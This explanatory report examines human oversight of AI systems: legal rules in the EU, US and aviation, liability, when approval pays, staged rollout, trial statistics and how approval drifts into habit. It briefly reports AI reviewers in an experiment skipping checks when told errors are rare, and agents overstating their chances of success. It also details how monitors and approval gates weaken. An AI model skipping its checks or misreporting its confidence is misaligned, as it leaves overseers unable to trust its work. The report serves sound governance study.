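The separate identity matters in a plant where the engineer and the model can both change a set-point. If both use the engineer's account, nobody can later tell which of them entered 11 °C.

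The guidance recommends that owners decide in advance how far the AI system's performance or safety may decline before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends that they plan how to bypass or replace the AI system, and add its possible failures to their existing safety and emergency procedures. Operators need to maintain their skills and practise checking the AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, so that manual control remains a realistic option.

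The agencies also advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model watches 1,000 machines, of which 10 are about to fail. If it detects 9 of them but also flags 5% of the healthy ones, it raises about 59 alarms, roughly 50 of them false. An operator who has to approve a repair for each alarm will soon expect an alarm to be false.

### Medical software in the United States

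US law draws its line according to whether a clinician can check the reasoning. Under a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so escapes regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from devices such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
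- It supports a health professional's decision on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

A program that warns a physician against steroids because the patient has diabetes could meet all four conditions if it shows which record and which guideline prompted the warning. An insulin pump's dosing algorithm is clearly a device, since no clinician reviews its doses. But an AI system that reads mammograms is also a device, even if a radiologist makes every diagnosis. The first condition excludes it because it analyses medical images, regardless of how its output is used.

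In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. Its earlier guidance had favoured software that offered several options over software that gave only one. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions may still fail the fourth condition, because a clinician may have no time to examine the basis for a recommendation.

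The fourth condition concerns what the software allows clinicians to do, so a program does not become a device because a doctor accepts every recommendation without opening the explanation. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, by contrast, routinely accepting recommendations in this way can turn them into decisions. The trials in which doctors followed planted errors suggest that the ability to review the basis for a recommendation offers little protection if doctors do not use it.

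### Aviation in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI systems by how much authority the person keeps. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning uses six levels:

| Level | What the AI system does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the person's choice of action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the person's direction | Full |
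| 2B | Decides and acts while the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts with safeguards; the person steps in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

Roughly between EASA's levels 2A and 2B, the human's role changes from approving the AI system's actions to supervising them. At 2A, the system might give an aircraft a new route once the controller has chosen it. At 2B, it might reroute aircraft on its own while the controller watches and can take over. EASA's detailed guidance in the paper covers only levels 1 and 2, which leaves out the systems with the least supervision.

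Article 14 does not apply to aircraft directly. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Machinery is also handled separately. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Who answers for harm

When software carries out an output directly, its owner usually can't blame the software. In the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

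The manufacturer may be liable as well. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, includes software and AI systems. People who suffer injury or certain other kinds of harm from a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Adding an approval step doesn't remove this liability, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If a defective AI system proposes a fatal dose and a nurse approves it, the patient's family can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer.

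Blame and compensation can fall on different parties. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomous systems in infrastructure blur responsibility between designers, operators and owners. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described one common result in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there misjudged the state of a stuck valve, but the light on their panel showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close, not whether it had closed.

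The Tempe crash partly supports Elish's argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator faced a charge of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Yet investigators had also criticised Uber, and the vehicle had given no useful warning. But an operator who was watching the road might have had time to respond, so Elish's argument is stronger against punishing the operator alone than against holding the operator responsible at all.

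An approval gate can create a crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system's failure, more easily than a monitoring job can, because the log names the person who approved each action. If the log also records what the screen showed and how many other requests arrived that hour, an investigator can judge whether the person who approved a wrong set-point had a fair chance to catch it. Someone who supervises actions that start immediately needs a similar record of when the first warning appeared.

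### What the rules leave out about joint decisions

Most of these rules concern a single AI system and the people around it, so they provide less guidance when several systems decide a question together.

Suppose a bank combines scores from three credit agencies, weighting them equally, and an employee nearly always follows the combined score. Each agency's score might not be decisive enough for the SCHUFA reasoning to apply. The bank's combined score probably would be a decision under that reasoning, so the bank would owe the applicant an explanation. But the bank might know only the three scores, not how the agencies calculated them. The applicant could then face the gap in protection that the CJEU wanted to close.

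The European Union's AI Act deals with combinations mainly through contracts. As amended, it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its AI components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Breaches can now lead to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. This requirement helps when one company assembles the parts and is responsible for the whole system, but it does little for a building where one vendor's system runs the chillers and another's runs the fans, since the two vendors may have no contract with each other. Even if both systems were high-risk, Article 14 would require that people can oversee each one, but it contains no separate duty to oversee their combined effect.

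The guidance from CISA and its partners comes closer. Its inventory of AI components and whatever depends on them would at least show an engineer that both systems act on the same air. The guidance also lists cascading failure among the risks of tightly coupled systems, but it contains no rule for weighing conflicting outputs and no advice on how many systems must agree before a plant acts.

Under the new product liability directive, a court judging whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The person still has to show that at least one product was defective, although courts can presume this in some technically complex cases. Proving a defect may be hard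 if both systems worked as designed and the harm came from an interaction that neither vendor could reasonably have foreseen.

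## Choosing a role and changing it

Where the law leaves the choice open, an organisation can start by asking whether human approval would prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

### When approval pays

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, H the harm it does if it takes effect, and c the reviewer's catch rate. Review then prevents an average of p × c × H in harm per output. It pays when

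p × c × H > cost of reviewing + cost of delay + cost of rejecting good outputs

Suppose a retailer's AI system places an extra order whenever a supplier offers a discount. It gets 1% of these orders wrong, and each wrong order costs $10,000, so without review, errors cost an average of $100 per order. The three costs of review add up to $16 per order, so review saves money only if the reviewer catches more than 16% of the errors. A reviewer who catches half of them prevents an average of $50 in losses per order. At 13.6%, the catch rate in Anthropic's test of human approval, review prevents only $13.60 in losses per order, which is less than it costs.

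Human oversight can be expensive. It made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer-service agent, according to a McKinsey finding cited in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times column by an executive at the database company MongoDB.

### When reviewers miss most errors

At a catch rate of 13.6%, direct execution costs $2.40 less per order than review, but errors still cost $100 per order. Whether the retailer should place the orders at all depends on the average gain per order before subtracting the cost of errors. The table compares two possible gains and adds a better form of review, which costs $25 and catches half of the errors.

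| Arrangement | Net result if an order gains $80 | Net result if an order gains $120 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra orders | $0 | $0 |
| Direct execution | −$20 | +$20 |
| Present review (13.6%, $16) | −$22.40 | +$17.60 |
| Better review (50%, $25) | +$5 | +$45 |

Better review is the best choice in both columns. If the retailer can't get it, direct execution is best when an order gains $120, but at $80 the retailer should stop placing the orders.

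Review may improve if checking becomes easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that reviewers who skim are weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, and skimming is rational when the harm feels remote. It cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with an AI system's output when checking took less effort or mistakes had greater consequences. It also warns that researchers have rarely tested whether such findings about suggestions apply to an agent's actions.

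AI reviewers can make the same calculation. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers learned how often the drafts they received contained errors and how long checking would take. Almost all checked either everything or nothing. At an error rate of 5%, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it would lose an expected 30 minutes. In that case, 54% of the reviewers checked every line. At 2%, three quarters checked nothing. An organisation that tells its automated checker that errors are rare may therefore get very little checking.

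### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses averages, which suit losses that an organisation can absorb many times. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion averages $1,000 per output, but a company bankrupted by that loss can't recover it through later outputs. Deaths and other irreversible harms raise the same problem, and many people would object to putting a price on them.

A person may also have a legal right to a human decision, whether or not human review is otherwise worthwhile. In the EU, for example, app workers have this right when a platform closes their accounts.

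Review has benefits that the catch rate doesn't measure. An employee who expects someone to check large payments may be less likely to feed a false invoice to the AI system. Reviewers' corrections also show developers where the system fails. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends keeping a share of decisions for people to make themselves, which maintains their skills and provides training data.

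The formula also treats each output separately, although an unnoticed error can cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a model in which the harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In its example, the basic harm per action is a third of the cost of review, so under the simple formula no action would be reviewed. When the spread of errors is included, reviewing about a fifth of the actions minimizes the total cost. The numbers are only illustrative, and the model counts no harm from reviewed actions, as if reviewers caught every error.

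The catch rate also depends on the reviewer's workload. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gradually tires. When software sent this reviewer all of the test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That share fell to 42% when the software sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real reviewers. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests the assumption is reasonable.

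### Sorting by action

One system can have several roles, so an organisation can sort the system's actions by how much harm a mistake would do, how easily someone could reverse it, and how likely the output is to be right. The system then carries out some actions directly, holds others for a person to approve, and refuses the rest.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the automation company Dayos chose the AI system's role in handling its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

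| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the employee who made it; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, accounting updates | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

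Dayos calls the first group fully automated, but the employee who made the request confirms or objects to the agent's proposal. A fix that can't go ahead without that confirmation is still a proposal. Dayos also counts access requests as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access two weeks later, but by then the person may have read or copied confidential data.

The order of the rules also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking the prohibitions first, then the list of actions that may run, and sending everything else to a person, so that an action nobody anticipated waits instead of running. Similarly, IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when the responsible person can't be reached.

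A July 2026 white paper from Singapore's central bank describes software that checks each of a financial agent's actions before execution and resolves it to "deny, escalate, auto-execute, or observe", according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026). The software lets an "observe" action go ahead but flags it for later review, as PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* explains. The white paper is not binding guidance.

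People may disagree about which group an action belongs in. Turan had an AI model classify 125 actions by a coding agent while playing reviewers with different attitudes. The model classified 45 of them as safe to run when playing the "cautious" reviewer and 87 when playing the "pragmatic" one. An organisation has to decide how much risk it accepts before software can sort actions for it.

### When the AI system's confidence is wrong

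Confidence is useful for sorting because it provides an estimate of p, the chance of an error. With review that costs $16 and catches half of the errors, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Harm if the output is wrong | Review pays when the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| $100 | 32% |
| $10,000 | 0.32% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0032% |

An AI system's confidence is well *calibrated* if the outputs it rates as 90% likely to be right are right about 90% of the time. Many agents are poorly calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of completing a task, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%.

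Suppose a failure by such an agent costs $100. Its stated confidence implies a 23% chance of failure, so review would save $11.50 on average. That is less than the review costs, so the software lets the action run. But the true chance of failure is 78%, and review would have saved $39 on average. Overconfidence therefore lets actions run without review when they would otherwise have waited for it.

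The scores can still help to rank cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence was consistently too high but still helped to tell cases more likely to succeed from those more likely to fail. To use the scores as probabilities, an organisation first has to recalibrate them against past results. If outputs with a stated confidence of 95% were right only 80% of the time, the sorting software should treat 95% as 80%. Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the assessing agent to look for bugs.

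Recalibration can't support the last row of the table, because confirming an error rate of 0.0032% would require tens of thousands of comparable cases. For actions with very high stakes, the role should therefore depend on the potential harm, regardless of the system's confidence.

### Introducing a system in stages

An organisation that doesn't yet know p can measure it before it gives up control. For the cooling model, the stages might be:

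1. *Running unseen.* The model calculates set-points from live data and software records them, but the existing rules still control the chiller. Engineers call this shadow mode.
2. *Proposals.* The engineer sees each set-point, and the chiller changes only after approval.
3. *Supervised execution.* The set-points take effect unless the engineer stops them.
4. *Direct execution.* The model acts within automatic limits, and people review its record later.

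Google's data-centre cooling moved from recommendations to direct control in a similar way. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in computer network operations, notes that a bad output mostly wastes people's time when the system only advises, but can make an unsafe change that people are slow to undo when the system has direct control. The survey therefore recommends stronger approval rules and clearer triggers for reversing changes as the system gains control.

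Shadow mode has limits as a test. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a safety checker for AI agents that ran in shadow mode beside an older rule-based one for more than 11 days and 30,204 actions. The two agreed 99.47% of the time. The new checker flagged 157 actions that the old one had passed, and wrongly flagged four. It then became the main checker. But the two could agree and both be wrong, and the developer who judged the disagreements already knew what the new checker had decided. Shadow mode also can't show how a cooling plant would respond to a model's set-points, because the chiller never receives them.

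An organization can also expand in stages who uses a system and what the system can access. IMDA reports that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025, at first only for its own staff, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. GovTech tested its controls for such connections before it began to include other agencies.

### How many clean trials are enough

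If an AI system's true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, an organisation can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 trials, that limit is about 0.1%.

In the retailer's case, an error rate below 0.1% would bring the average harm per order below $10. A $16 review would then cost more than it saved, even if the reviewer caught every error. If a wrong order cost $1 million instead, the retailer would need about 187,500 error-free trials to reach the same conclusion, so testing is unlikely to justify direct execution.

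A small number of successful trials is weak evidence of reliability. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate that ten clean approvals are still consistent with a failure rate of 25.9%. They criticise the common practice of letting an agent act alone after ten approvals, and admit that their own software uses that number by default. Even 100 trials can be too few. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which tests robot skills, a skill that has to abort 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without an abort.

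A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so with one failure the retailer would need about 4,700 trials to support a failure rate below 0.1%. It has to count that failure, because if it fixed the fault and restarted the count after each failure, it would eventually get a clean run by luck.

The trials must also take place in conditions like those of later use. A cooling model that acts every five minutes completes 3,000 trials in about ten and a half days, but ten mild days in spring provide little evidence about how it will perform in a heatwave. The trials also aren't independent, since each set-point is usually much like the last.

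Evidence from one setting can only partly carry over to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which automated vehicles have completed 200 clean scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in their safety from 84.4% to only about 89.9%, and further evidence from the old setting adds very little.

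A trial under human approval counts as a success only if the output was correct, not merely because someone approved it. If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, most errors would be recorded as successes unless someone checked the results later. An error that the reviewer stopped must still count as a failure of the AI system, because nobody will stop it in direct execution.

A low failure rate per action can still produce frequent failures. A model that chooses 288 set-points a day and fails on 0.1% of them would fail about twice a week. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, which accounts for this by predicting the chance of operating without failure over a limited future period. That prediction determines how far to expand. A fleet might begin with a few vehicles, whose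 safe operation would justify adding more.

The software company GitLab advises setting a numerical threshold before each step towards autonomy. Once a system passes, GitLab wants reviewers to ask regularly why it hasn't been given more autonomy. That question is reasonable for routine work, but it puts pressure on staff to expand the system's role. Where one mistake could cost $1 million, it is enough to answer that no realistic trial could provide the evidence to justify more autonomy.

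### Roles that change without a decision

A system can also gain autonomy through habit, without anyone deciding to give it more. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve proposals as a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its configuration suggests. Its outputs are still proposals, but the protection against errors is close to that of direct execution, and the system lacks the automatic limits that engineers would have added if they had chosen direct execution.

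Software that learns from past approvals which actions to allow can make the habit of careless approval permanent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect fatigue rather than trust, and a system that learned from it would remove the prompts that people had stopped reading.

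Broad standing permissions have a similar effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what an agent can do. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code in June 2026 had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had practically equivalent rules, such as allowing any command that starts with "python". A user may write that rule to run one harmless script, but it also allows every other Python program. The share of users with standing rules for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

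According to IMDA, Tencent limits this drift in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. Approval to edit files expires at the end of the session. If a command resembles an approved one but contains a suspicious addition, the agent has to ask again.

A growing volume of proposals can change a role even if every setting stays the same. An engineer who has two hours a day for 20 proposals can spend six minutes on each. If the agent starts sending 400, the engineer has 18 seconds for each. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and deciding in advance what happens above it. The system could slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

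A new model version, a new tool or a different task can invalidate an AI system's record of clean trials, because an earlier system produced that record. IMDA recommends listing the changes that trigger a fresh review and making the review stricter for larger changes.

### Signs of drift and the way back

Several measurements can show that approval is weakening, but most have an innocent explanation as well.

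| Sign | Possible warning | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate rises towards 100% | Reviewers approve by habit | The AI system has improved |
| Time per review falls | Reviewers no longer read the proposals | They recognise routine cases faster |
| Reviewers stop editing proposals | They accept whatever they see | The proposals need fewer corrections |
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Reviewers miss real errors too | The planted errors have become harder |

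Planted errors are the most informative of these signs, as long as their difficulty stays the same. Reid and colleagues suggest having reviewers judge past cases with plenty of time and comparing the results with what they catch under a normal workload. The difference shows how many errors they miss because of the workload. In the retailer's case, review would no longer be worth its cost if the catch rate fell below 16%.

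The organisation should set the conditions for returning to a stricter role before it relaxes the current one. For a system that executes its outputs directly, they might include:

- any failure with serious or irreversible harm;
- more small failures than the measured rate would explain;
- a change to the model, its tools or the conditions it works in;
- automatic limits or the fallback controller stepping in more often than expected.

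Software can apply some of these conditions by itself. If Claude Code's automated checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the program returns to manual approval. In Taneja and Weber's system, rejecting one action resets the agent's count of clean runs for that kind of action to zero. Thirteen of the system's 33 kinds of action always need approval, whatever the agent's record.

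Returning to human approval helps only if the reviewers can catch bad proposals. If their catch rate has fallen because they have too many proposals to review, sending them more will lower it further. The organisation then has to reduce the number of actions, or stop the riskiest ones until review improves.
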